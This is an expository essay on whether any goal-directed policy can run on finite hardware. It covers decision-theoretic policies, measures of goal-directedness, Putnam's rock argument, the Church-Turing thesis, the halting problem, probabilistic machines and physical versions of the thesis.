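# Can any goal-directed policy be implemented on finite hardware, and what does the Church-Turing thesis settle?

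## Policies, goals and the machines that run them

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule that determines what an agent does next, given whatever has happened to it so far. People often describe computers as universal, meaning that one machine can run any program. It seems to follow that a computer could follow any policy, and so pursue any goal. This argument usually relies on the Church-Turing thesis, which is based on work by the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s. The thesis holds that a certain simple abstract computer can work out anything a person could work out by rote with exact instructions, paper and pencil.

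The argument matters in AI because of the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it could ultimately want. Some defences of that claim begin with idealised programs that accept any goal. But the Church-Turing thesis is about which functions can be computed by a step-by-step method. It doesn't cover goals, how much memory a machine has or how soon it must act. Getting from "computers are universal" to "some machine could pursue this goal" takes several steps, and one can fail even if the others hold.

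### A robot in a corridor

A robot stands in the middle of a corridor. A charger is at the left or right end, with equal probability, and a lamp lights up on one side. The lamp is on the charger's side nine times out of ten. The robot's sensor detects the lamp, and the robot rolls to one end, where it either finds the charger or doesn't.

A *history* is the finite record of an agent's observations and actions so far. Before it moves, the robot has one of two histories, "lamp left" or "lamp right". A *policy* is a function from histories to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. With two histories and two actions there are four policies that involve no chance: always left, always right, toward the lamp, and away from it. A *utility function* scores complete histories or outcomes, and so states a goal exactly. Here it gives 1 for finding the charger and 0 for missing it. The *expected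 utility* of a policy π is the average score, with each complete history h weighted by its probability when π runs in that environment:

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π, environment) × U(h)

Rolling toward the lamp has an expected utility of 0.9. The two constant policies get 0.5 each, and rolling away from the lamp gets 0.1. Choosing at random does not help, since a robot that rolls toward the lamp with probability p and away from it otherwise gets 0.1 + 0.8p, which is highest at p = 1. Rolling toward the lamp is therefore the *best policy*, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected utility for this goal in this environment. A *near-best* policy comes within a stated margin ε of the highest achievable expected utility. If ε is 0.05, a robot that rolls toward the lamp with probability at least 0.9375 qualifies. Which policy is best also depends on the environment. If the lamp were wrong nine times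 out of ten, rolling toward it would be the worst policy, with an expected utility of 0.1.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the same definitions for tasks that continue indefinitely. Its utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every step, and the value of a policy is the expected sum of those numbers, with later ones reduced by a discount factor below 1. That sum is still a score for the whole history. The number of policies grows with the number of steps. If the robot gets a second look at the lamp and a second move, there are ten histories after which it must act (two before the first move and eight before the second), so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies. Any single run passes through only two of these histories, but a policy also specifies what to do after the other eight.

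### Finite memory and unlimited tape

The simplest machine that can run a policy is a *finite-state machine*, which has a fixed number of possible internal states and no further memory. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) defines such a machine as a set of states, inputs and outputs, with a table that gives the next state and the output for each pair of input and state. For example, a thermostat has two states, heating and idle. A reading below 19 degrees puts it into the heating state, a reading above 21 puts it into the idle state, and anything in between leaves its state unchanged. The thermostat has only one bit of memory, but its table fixes an action after each of the infinitely many possible sequences of temperatures. It therefore runs a policy in the full sense, although its actions depend on very little of the history.

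A *Turing machine* also has finitely many internal states, but it works on an unlimited tape. At each step it reads the symbol on one square, and its table determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters. Turing showed that some of these machines are *universal*, meaning that they can take a description of any other Turing machine, along with that machine's input, and produce the same output. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that computers can't compute everything, because most functions cannot be computed by any Turing machine.

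A real computer is a finite-state machine. We can add memory to it, but only a finite amount. A laptop with 16 gigabytes has about 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, so its memory alone has 2 to the power of 1.28 × 10¹¹ possible states, a number with about 39 billion digits. A deterministic machine with finitely many states and no fresh input must eventually repeat itself. With that many states, this guarantee has no practical use, and computer scientists usually model the laptop as a Turing machine and treat running out of memory as a mishap. This model works well while the memory lasts, but it misleads when a result depends on an endless tape, as the universality result does.

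### When every behaviour serves a goal

It is easy to find a goal for any machine. The robot that rolls away from the lamp is very bad at finding the charger, but it is certain to get the maximum score on a utility function that gives 1 if every action in the history is the one its policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, which maximises a function that returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does in each situation.

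McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every deterministic policy is the only best one for some combination of goal and environment. In their framework, a goal is an event, and the ideal agent maximises the probability that the event happens at least once. Their proof constructs an environment in which a single departure from the policy makes success impossible. A policy that involves chance can at most tie for best, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would each do as well. A simpler way to make any policy optimal is to choose a utility function that is zero everywhere, for which all behaviour is optimal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) mention this example in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, along with a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees and so can be described as having that goal.

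*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah in three steps: any behaviour maximises some utility function; not all behaviour is goal-directed; so maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. This seems right, but the construction still has a legitimate use. *General purpose intelligence*, an essay defending the orthogonality thesis, uses it to turn rule-based moralities into utility functions, assigning 1 to an agent that always makes the correct decision. "Follow policy π" is also a perfectly good goal if someone states it in advance, but if no program computes π, no program can be relied on to achieve that goal. The construction guarantees that a machine can achieve the goal only when someone starts with the machine and invents the goal to fit its behaviour.

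Most attempts to define goal-directed behaviour in a way that excludes some behaviour start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which one may treat a thing as having goals when doing so helps to predict it. Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation that compares two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A "device" description lists responses to inputs. In an "agent" description, the system has a utility function and takes the best action for it, apart from some rate of error. Each kind starts with a probability of one half, and after applying Bayes' rule, the more probable kind is the one that gave the observed actions the higher probability.

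An experiment compared device and agent descriptions of a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. The device descriptions allowed the triangle to react only to the kind of cell in front and to its last move, while the agent descriptions gave it one of four goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description won by odds of more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description won by more than 900 to one. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach at all. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the temperature near the setting". The network that picked moves for the go program AlphaGo only reacts to the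 board, but a list of its reactions would be enormously longer than "it wants to win at go".

The result depends heavily on which descriptions the observer includes in the two lists. In one run, the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned toward another. The comparison clearly favored the agent descriptions if they allowed a change of goal midway, but it favored the device description if they allowed only one goal per run. Comparing descriptions by length alone is also unreliable, because a goal combined with a general planning program is itself a program from inputs to outputs. Redescribing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the fixed length of the planner. For this reason, Orseau and colleagues also consider a measure that counts running time as well as length.

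MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, go at it differently. They pick a utility function and, for each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, take the most random policy that reaches it. They then find which of these random-as-possible policies best predicts the actual behaviour, and subtract what a blind guess would have scored. Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, which is the robot's problem with a lamp that never errs. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives its actions an average log-probability of −0.50, a coin toss gives −0.69, and the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too. The measure registers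 how unlikely it is that the result is an accident.)

Utility may depend only on variables the observer chooses, such as where the mouse ends up, so the observer can rule out the trivial utility function by leaving out the mouse's own actions. If those actions are included, every deterministic policy again gets the highest score, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a difference in the first move takes them to different parts of the environment.

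In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that the problem is more fundamental. Some of their counterexamples are not very damaging. For example, they observe that if there is no cheese in the maze, all behaviour is equally directed at cheese, but the measure then gives all behaviour a score of 0, which seems correct. Their point about detail is harder to answer. The same runs through the maze fit a mouse that wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the formula doesn't determine which. They conclude that a score measures how well a model fits a system and is not an objective property of the system. Abel and colleagues similarly argue that agency in general depends on choices such as where one draws the system's boundary and which goals one counts as meaningful.

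One response is to look inside the system. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B steer through text grids to a goal square and compared its moves with the optimal ones. When they left a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. The moves alone hardly settle whether the model had a second, small goal or lapsed in pursuing the first. So they also trained classifiers on the model's internal activations and decoded a coarse map of where the agent and the goal were. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. The study covers only one model on one kind of task, but it provides evidence about the model's internals that a list of moves could not.

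All of these disputes are about inferring a goal from behaviour. When we ask whether hardware can carry out any goal-directed policy, we start with the goal instead. Someone states the utility function first, then looks for a machine whose policy is best or near-best by that standard. The robot's builder, for example, already knows that the goal is the charger. For this purpose, "goal-directed" can mean "best or near-best for a goal stated beforehand", and the problem of detail is left to whoever writes the utility function.

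### When every rock runs every program

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state machine without inputs and outputs. An open system is one exposed to its surroundings, so the proof covers even a rock.

Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B, so that in the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 it runs through ABABABA. A rock can be described as doing the same. Putnam argues that the rock's total physical state is never the same twice, because radiation and gravity from outside affect it all the time. Let s₁ be the set of states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through ABABABA on schedule. The same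 method works for any other sequence and any other object that never repeats a state. If this is all it takes to implement a program, every such object runs every program, and there is no point in asking which programs a machine can run.

Chalmers replied that the recipe captures only a *trace*, the series of states that one run went through. A machine's table is made of conditionals, such as "if in A, go to B", which must hold however the machine came to be in A. The rock fails this test because it might have entered a different state if its surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03. Most tables also have rows that a given run never uses, such as "if in C, go to D", and nothing in the rock corresponds to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example, in which a rock warms degree by degree in the morning sun. If its successive temperatures are labelled 0, 1,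 0, 1, the rock mimics a NOT gate, a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, with its output wired back to its input. But if the rock is brought to the first temperature in the evening, it may well not warm up at all.

However, Chalmers himself found that any object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings satisfies all the conditionals of any machine without inputs. The clock steps through one sequence of states, and each further setting of the dial supplies another sequence to cover the rows of the machine's table that the first leaves unused. He took this to show how little structure such machines have. A clock and dial are not enough for a machine with inputs, because its next state depends on what arrives, while the clock ticks on regardless. Adding a memory that enters a different state for every possible series of inputs solves this problem. An object with that memory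 and a dial implements every finite-state machine that has the same outputs for the same inputs. So a box that always prints zero, if it has such a memory and dial, counts as running a program that tests numbers for primality and then prints zero either way.

This is awkward for a theory of the mind, and Chalmers dealt with it by requiring the parts of a machine's internal state to correspond to separate parts of the physical object. It seems harmless for policies, because a policy is a pattern of actions given histories. Two machines that act the same way given every possible history run the same policy, whatever goes on inside them. The patched-up box still needs the right outputs for all inputs, which the rock cannot provide. A film of the robot rolling left when the lamp is on the left matches its best policy, but a toy that can only roll left would have produced the same film.

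Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker result than Putnam's, that over a finite stretch of time every open system implements the trace of a machine's run. Accepting this does not weaken the argument here, because a trace is a single history. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, prove that a system with the power of a universal machine can be decoded as running any program. But their decoding picks out the starting states in which that program is already loaded, which is the ordinary sense in which a computer is programmable. They also distinguish computers that people build, where the engineer chooses the decoding before the machine starts, from brains, cells or insect colonies, where a scientist has to infer or impose one. The philosopher Jack Copeland similarly objected that the labels in Putnam's rock example are assigned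 after the fact.

Together, these replies give a workable definition. A machine *implements* a policy if, under a coding of observations and actions chosen beforehand, it would respond as the policy prescribes after every possible history, including those it never meets. For a machine with a limited working life, this covers only histories short enough to fit within that life.

### Four separate questions

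Once the goal is on the table and "implement" has this meaning, asking whether a machine could carry out the best policy for a goal means asking four things:

1. Does a best policy exist?
2. Does a program compute it?
3. Does the program fit the machine?
4. Does it answer in time?

For the robot in the corridor, the answer to every question is yes. Its best policy is easy to find, and the program, "go where the lamp is", needs almost no memory or time. For other goals the answers differ. *General purpose intelligence* appeals to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which accepts any utility function and which the essay describes as more successful than any other agent, up to a finite constant. No program computes AIXI, so the answer to the second question is no. Computable variants exist, but the essay acknowledges that they need "incredibly large amounts of computing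 resources", which moves the difficulty to the third and fourth questions. Some goals have no best policy, because for every policy there is a better one, and we can then ask the remaining questions only about a near-best policy. The Church-Turing thesis bears directly on only the second question.

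## What the Church-Turing thesis says

When Alonzo Church and Alan Turing wrote about computation in 1936, a "computer" was a person. Businesses, governments and research establishments employed many thousands of them to do calculations by following fixed rules. The Church-Turing thesis is about what such a person could calculate, given unlimited time, paper and patience.

It concerns *effective methods*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions that an effective method has to meet:

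1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each written with finitely many symbols.
2. Anyone who carries it out without error gets the result in a finite number of steps.
3. A person could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil.
4. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

Long multiplication is an effective method. So is the truth-table test in logic, which checks whether a formula is true for every combination of true and false values its variables can take. A formula with 40 variables has about a trillion combinations, so nobody could finish the test by hand, but it still counts as effective because a method only has to produce the answer eventually when its steps are followed by rote.

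Church and Turing needed an exact definition of "effective method" because they wanted to prove that no such method exists for a particular problem. In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had called for a method that would decide, for any formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is provable. Presenting such a method would be enough to show that one exists, but proving that none exists requires a claim about all possible methods. Turing proposed that a function has an effective method only if a Turing machine computes it. Church made the same proposal using the "recursive" functions and the "lambda-definable" functions, two classes defined without reference to machines. All three definitions cover the same functions of whole numbers. Church and Turing each used the thesis to conclude that the method Hilbert and Ackermann wanted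 does not exist.

The converse of the thesis is that every function a Turing machine can compute has an effective method. This is easy to establish, because a Turing machine's table is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow by rote.

The Church-Turing thesis implies that a Turing machine can run any policy for which someone could write down rote instructions that lead from any history to the next action. It doesn't establish that a given policy has such instructions, and most policies don't.

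### Turing's clerk

In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) argued for the thesis by asking what a person does when calculating on paper and then describing a machine that does the same.

| The clerk | The machine |
|---|---|
| writes on squared paper, using a finite stock of symbols | has a tape divided into squares, and the same stock of symbols |
| has finitely many states of mind that matter to the calculation | has an internal state for each of them |
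| sees at most B squares at once | scans B squares at once |
| looks next at squares no more than L squares away | moves no more than L squares at a time |
| changes at most one symbol in a step, on a square in view | does the same |
| acts as the symbols in view and the present state of mind determine | acts as its table prescribes for the scanned symbols and internal state |

Turing defended these limits by pointing to what people can tell apart. With infinitely many symbols, some would differ by arbitrarily little and the clerk would confuse them. Turing thought the same was true of states of mind. Long numerals are strings of simpler symbols, and nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The clerk has to compare them digit by digit, perhaps ticking the digits off in pencil, and a machine can copy each of those steps.

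A standard Turing machine reads only one square at a time, but it can simulate the machine in the table by reading the B squares one after another and recording their symbols in its internal state. Five squares with ten possible symbols each allow 100,000 combinations, so the standard machine needs many more states, but still finitely many.

The move from paper to tape is less obvious than Turing made it sound. His student Robin Gandy complained that Turing argued this point "much too briefly". For example, in long multiplication the clerk often looks from one digit to the one above it. If we lay the rows end to end on a tape, those two digits may be far apart, and the machine has to move back and forth between them, leaving marks to keep its place. This takes many more steps but gives the same answer.

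The logician Kurt Gödel, who had at first found Turing's analysis entirely convincing, later objected to the limit on states of mind. A mind is always developing, he wrote, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. Turing had a version of the argument that avoids states of mind. In it, the clerk stops after every step and leaves a note explaining how to go on. The notes can be any length, provided that a fixed rule leads from each note and tape to the next. *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022) includes another reply, from the logician Stephen Kleene. Kleene pointed out that a method is something one mathematician can explain completely to another before either uses it. A mathematician who keeps having new ideas may be doing something that no machine does, but is not following an effective method.

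### Evidence and proof

Other people arrived at the same class of functions independently. Five months after Turing submitted his paper, the logician Emil Post submitted a very similar account, in which a worker moves along a row of boxes, marking and erasing them. Later definitions, including all general-purpose programming languages, produced the same class. This agreement is good evidence for the thesis, though the logician Georg Kreisel asked "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" A similar error occurred in the 1920s, when the "primitive recursive" functions, which need only loops whose length is fixed before they start, seemed to include everything a person could calculate by rote. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that anyone could calculate by rote but that grows too fast to be primitive recursive. Nobody has found such a counterexample to Turing's definition in 90 years.

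Turing did not think the thesis could be proved. He wrote that all arguments for it were "bound to be, fundamentally, appeals to intuition", and in 1954 he gave a closely related claim a status "something between a theorem and a definition". Others have tried to prove it anyway. In 2008 Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich derived a version of it from four axioms, which Gurevich (2025), in *Basic interactive algorithms*, explains:

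- An algorithm goes from state to state by a fixed rule.
- Each state is a structure in the sense of mathematical logic, roughly a collection of objects with operations on them.
- In a single step the algorithm examines only a bounded part of the state.
- The initial state is bare.

Without the last axiom, an algorithm could start with a complete list of the answers to a problem that no machine can solve, and look them up.

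In *From the Church-Turing Thesis to the First-Order Algorithm Theorem*, the philosopher Saul Kripke (2000) objected that logicians had come to rely too heavily on Turing's analysis of the clerk to support the thesis. He preferred to treat a calculation as a deduction. For instance, it follows logically from "put 2 in r, then add 3 to r" that r is now 5. If first-order logic can express every step of a calculation, Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of the result, and a Turing machine can find that proof by going through all possible proofs in order.

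The computer scientist Michael Rabin called this circular. Anyone who doubts the thesis can also suspect that there is a stronger logic, whose proofs only a stronger machine could check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects similarly to the axioms. Only people who already agree that the axioms describe effective methods correctly will find them convincing, and the claim that they do is another unproved thesis of much the same kind. Boker and Dershowitz note the usual reply, that every proof has to start from some axioms.

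The objection seems correct, but the derivations are still useful because they replace one broad intuition with several narrower ones. Anyone who proposes a counterexample must say which of these is wrong. They might argue, for example, that the clerk can take in an unlimited amount at a single glance, or starts with information that nobody calculated. When asking which policies have programs, it is reasonable to rely on the thesis as if it were a theorem.

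The computer scientist Peter Shor complained that the axioms are false in the real world because they cover neither probabilistic nor quantum computation. Gurevich replied that Shor was thinking of a different thesis, about what physical devices can compute. Gurevich himself believes that thesis cannot be true. The 1936 thesis is about deterministic rote work. A separate claim, the extended Church-Turing thesis, is about speed.

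### Most policies have no program

An agent could act forever, at each step making one of finitely many observations and then going left or right. Every history is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so we can list all the histories by length and then alphabetically, as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. Programs are finite strings too, so we can list them in the same way. (Turing remarked that the computable numbers, numerous as they are, are "nevertheless enumerable".) If we remove every program that fails to answer "left" or "right" after at least one history, the remaining programs, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, compute all the computable deterministic policies.

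Let D be the policy that, after each history hₙ, does the opposite of what Pₙ does. For example, if P₁ goes left after h₁, D goes right. D differs from every program on the list after at least one history, so no program computes it.

Like D, a typical policy has no program. Suppose we choose a policy at random by tossing a fair coin for every history. The probability that it agrees with P₁ on the first k histories is 1/2ᵏ, which falls toward zero as k grows, so the probability that it agrees with P₁ everywhere is zero. The same is true of every other program. Because we can number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, the rules of probability let us add up these zeros, so with probability 1 the policy has no program.

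This argument applies to behaviour as well as to policies. These are different, because two policies behave identically if they disagree only after histories that neither would ever bring about. But even an agent that observes the same thing at every step can go left or right each time, and there are more infinite sequences of lefts and rights than there are programs.

The argument requires histories of unlimited length. If the agent stops after a fixed number of steps, it has only finitely many histories, so a program can implement any deterministic policy with a *lookup table*, which lists each history with its action. For example, a ten-row table is enough for any of the 1,024 deterministic policies of the robot that gets two looks at the lamp. In other cases, the table may be much too long for any real machine.

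Most policies without programs have no pattern and cannot be described in a finite number of words, so nobody would want an agent to follow one. To find out whether a policy that someone might want can lack a program, we need a specific example.

### The halting problem

No program can follow the definition of D, which requires finding the nth program on the list, running it on the nth history, and doing the opposite. Such a program would itself be on the list, at some number K, so after history h_K it would have to do the opposite of what it does. The step it can't carry out is crossing out the right programs, because that requires knowing which of them will run forever without giving an answer.

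Turing proved a result of this kind by imagining a machine that tests other machines, one after another, to see whether they go on printing digits forever. When it reaches its own number, its instructions for finding the next digit amount to "work out the digit you are about to print, then print it", and it gets stuck. He concluded that no machine can test every machine correctly in this way. He also showed that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0.

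The best-known version is the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. People often credit it to Turing, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it originated with the logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s. For the proof, suppose that a program H correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs forever" for any program and input. We can then write a program C that takes the text of a program p and uses H to determine what p does when given its own text as input. C then loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs forever".

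When C runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong in both cases, so no program can do what H was supposed to do, which was to give the right answer every time.

Many related questions are easy. Running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within a million steps. If a program does stop, running it will eventually show this. But no program can recognise every case in which a program never stops. Some program can still get any given finite set of cases right, because some lookup table contains all the correct answers. Turing wrote of his own problem that it might be possible to calculate any given number of the answers, but that sooner or later "an essentially new method is necessary".

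This gives a policy that is easy to describe but that no program can implement. At each step, an agent sees a new program on a screen and presses a green button if the program would halt or a red one if it would run forever. Every program has a correct button, so the policy is a well-defined function, but a machine that computed it would solve the halting problem. If the Church-Turing thesis is true, a clerk couldn't follow this policy by rote either. The proof covers only Turing machines, and whether some other physical device could carry out the policy is a question for physics.

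To ensure that an agent always responds, one could write its program in a language in which every program is guaranteed to stop. But then there is nothing to cross out, so for any such language the recipe for D produces a computable policy that no program in the language computes.

### Agents that never stop

A computable function takes a finite input and returns an answer after finitely many steps, whereas an agent may run for years and receive new input all the time. The computer scientists Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin argued that interactive computation of this sort shows the Church-Turing thesis to be a myth. Boker and Dershowitz describe a simple way to fit it in. An interactive program computes the same function in every round, and the input to that function is whatever the program kept from the previous round, together with whatever has just arrived from outside. For an agent we can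 write this as

f(memory, latest action and observation) = (new memory, next action)

A deterministic policy has a program exactly when it has a computable f of this form. If we have a program for the policy, the memory can hold the whole history, and f can add the latest events to it and run the program. If we have f instead, we can compute what the policy does after any history by starting with an empty memory and applying f to the recorded actions and observations one at a time. The agent never halts, but the computation of each decision does, and the thesis applies to each of these computations.

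In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared Wegner and Goldin's argument to a complaint that Turing machines can't toast bread. A Turing machine can interact if it is connected to a communication device, just as it can toast bread if it is connected to a toaster.

Interaction can give a machine information it couldn't have computed. Suppose a screen shows the digits of an uncomputable number one by one, and a robot copies each digit onto paper. No Turing machine working alone could write what the robot writes, but the robot's policy, "copy the last digit", is very simple. So an agent's behaviour may be uncomputable even though its policy has a program.

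Gurevich treats all outside help as answers from an "oracle", a source that an algorithm can query but whose workings are not part of the algorithm. One of his examples is the ancient ruler-and-compass method for drawing a tangent to a circle from a point outside it. Two circles cross at two points, and the instructions say to choose either one. In his view, algorithms are always deterministic, and the choice comes from whoever carries out the instructions. Turing had already described "choice machines", which stop at certain points until an external operator makes a choice. If the same query can get different answers at different times, a program that needs the chosen point twice must store it the first time. An agent's history stores such choices automatically, since it includes the actions the agent took.

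### Flipping coins

A policy may also return probabilities over actions. A Turing machine is deterministic, but it can compute the probabilities and use flips of a fair coin to choose the action. Suppose the robot in the corridor should roll toward the lamp with probability 15/16. It flips the coin up to four times and rolls toward the lamp as soon as it gets tails. If it gets four heads, which happens with probability 1/16, it rolls away.

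The same idea works for any probability whose binary digits a program can compute. The robot reads the flips as the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1 and compares them with the target's digits until a pair differs, which takes two flips on average. If the random number is smaller, the robot rolls toward the lamp. No such program exists for an uncomputable probability, but the robot can use a nearby computable number. The robot's expected utility is 0.1 + 0.8p, so an error of one millionth in p changes it by less than one millionth.

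A machine that can flip a coin still can't solve the halting problem if the coin's probability of heads is a computable number, as it is for a fair coin. In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues showed that such a machine can't do anything that an ordinary one can't.

If a machine uses a fair coin and gives the right answer to each question with probability above one half, a program without a coin can find the same answers. It simulates the machine on every possible sequence of one flip, then every sequence of two flips, and so on, running each simulation for as many steps as there are flips. It stops when more than half of the sequences of the current length lead to the same answer. Only the right answer can reach that share, and it eventually will. This method is slow because each extra flip doubles the number of sequences.

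Random choice can therefore make a calculation faster without making anything new computable. One example is Rabin's test for prime numbers, which Gurevich presents as an ordinary program that queries an oracle for random numbers. If a number isn't prime, each random draw has at least a three-quarters chance of showing this, so the chance that ten draws all miss it is below one in a million.

A machine that flips a fair coin forever and prints the results will, with probability 1, print a sequence that no program computes, but we can't choose which one. De Leeuw and colleagues showed that if such a machine has any chance above zero of producing a given infinite set of outputs, an ordinary machine can produce that set too. A fair coin therefore doesn't help the agent with the green and red buttons, because its chance of pressing the right button every time is still zero.

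The answer changes if the coin's probability of heads is an uncomputable number. A machine can flip the coin repeatedly to estimate that number and print its digits, with as small a risk of error as one likes. No ordinary program can print them. But getting twenty binary digits takes on the order of a trillion flips. The digits are also useful only if they encode the answers to some problem, and nobody knows how to make a coin whose bias encodes the halting problem.

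## Whether physical machines and brains obey the same limit

No Turing machine can do the job of the agent with the green and red buttons, which has to tell programs that halt from programs that run forever. But Turing's argument for the Church-Turing thesis depends on limits on what a human clerk can take in at a glance and write down in one step, and a machine may not have those limits. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?*, mention the Game of Life, in which all the cells of a grid change at the same moment, however many there are. This violates Turing's assumptions about the clerk, but a Turing machine can still work out the next grid one cell at a time. Some other device might violate those assumptions and also compute something that no Turing machine can.

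Many different definitions of computability cover the same functions, but their agreement is not evidence that machines have the same limit, because the definitions were attempts to describe what a person can do by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a fallacy to infer a limit on machines from this agreement, as people sometimes do.

What machines can do depends on physics and on how much of it we consider. Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, distinguish three meanings of "computable". A function may have a mathematical algorithm. An idealised device may be able to compute it under some physical theory, such as general relativity. Or a device may be able to compute it within the universe's actual contents and lifespan. If the universe ends before the longer calculations finish, most functions that a Turing machine can compute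 are not computable in this last sense. The debate about *hypercomputers*, machines that could compute functions no Turing machine can, is mostly about idealised devices.

### Three claims about physics

Several claims go by the name "physical Church-Turing thesis". In order of increasing strength, the main ones are:

- *Thesis M:* a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can calculate.
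- *The Deutsch-Wolfram thesis:* a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy.
- *The Total thesis:* a Turing machine can calculate every physical aspect of the behaviour of any physical system, to any desired accuracy.

Copeland and Shagrir call claims of these kinds modest, bold and super-bold. A machine that refuted Thesis M would also refute the two stronger claims, but they could be false even if Thesis M is true. Thesis M matters most for policies because it rules out a device that always presses the right button.

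### Gandy's machines

Turing's student Gandy distinguished Thesis M from Turing's own thesis in 1980. He noted that Thesis M is false for some machines that obey Newton's physics, in which rigid rods can have any length and messengers can travel at any speed. He also set aside analogue machines, whose quantities vary continuously. For discrete, deterministic mechanical devices he proposed four principles:

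1. Finite sets describe the device's states, and a fixed function leads from each description to the next.
2. Parts may contain smaller parts, but only down to a bounded number of levels.
3. The basic parts come in a bounded number of types, and they fit together into the whole in only one way.
4. Whatever changes in one step depends only on its immediate surroundings.

The physical reasons for these principles are that components have a minimum size and signals have a maximum speed. Gandy proved that if a device satisfies all four principles, a Turing machine can calculate anything the device can.

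*The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (Arrighi and Dowek, 2011) gives a version of the proof that is easier to picture. It divides space into cubes. If a finite region can hold only a finite amount of information, each cube has finitely many possible states. If space is the same everywhere, every cube has the same set of possible states. Over a short enough time, influences reach only neighbouring cubes, so a cube's next state depends on the current states of 27 cubes, including itself. If each cube had only two possible states, a table with 2²⁷ rows, about 134 million, would contain the whole law of motion. A program can apply this table repeatedly, provided the law stays the same over time and all but a finite region is empty at the start.

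The proof needs each of these assumptions. If a cube could hold any whole number, the law of motion might replace n with 1 when the nth program halts and with 0 when it doesn't. If the law could vary over time, it might flip a cube at step n only when the nth program halts. And if space did not start almost empty, its initial state could already contain the answers to the halting problem.

Quantum theory contradicts the assumption that a finite region has finitely many states, since even a single quantum bit has infinitely many. *Practical intractability* (2012), a critique of the hypercomputation movement, defends Gandy's principles as consistent with quantum mechanics, but this is right only about what measurements can reveal. Quantum computers as people design them don't compute anything new, because anyone could simulate one with pencil and paper by multiplying matrices, though very slowly.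 But the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the basic postulates of quantum theory would also allow a process that computes the halting function in one step. Arrighi and Dowek prove a quantum version of Gandy's theorem by adding assumptions that exclude such processes. They assume that a measurement on a finite region has finitely many possible outcomes, that influences travel at a bounded speed, and that the numbers describing a state do not encode something uncomputable.

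These proofs show which physical assumptions would make Thesis M true, but they can't show that every device satisfies them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gandy's principles leave out some algorithms whose parts don't run on a common clock, as well as computers that exploit general relativity.

### Simulating any physical system

In 1985 the physicists Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch independently proposed that a universal computer can simulate any physical system. Deutsch wanted the simulation to be perfect, but he recognized that a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate a continuous system, because such a system has more possible states than there are programs. The usual version therefore requires only that the simulation can be made as accurate as desired. Deutsch also thought that such a physical principle underlies the Church-Turing thesis. *Quantum Information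 Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* attributes this view to confusion about the notion of computation. The 1936 thesis is about what a human clerk can compute by following rules, so it would still stand if the physical principle were false.

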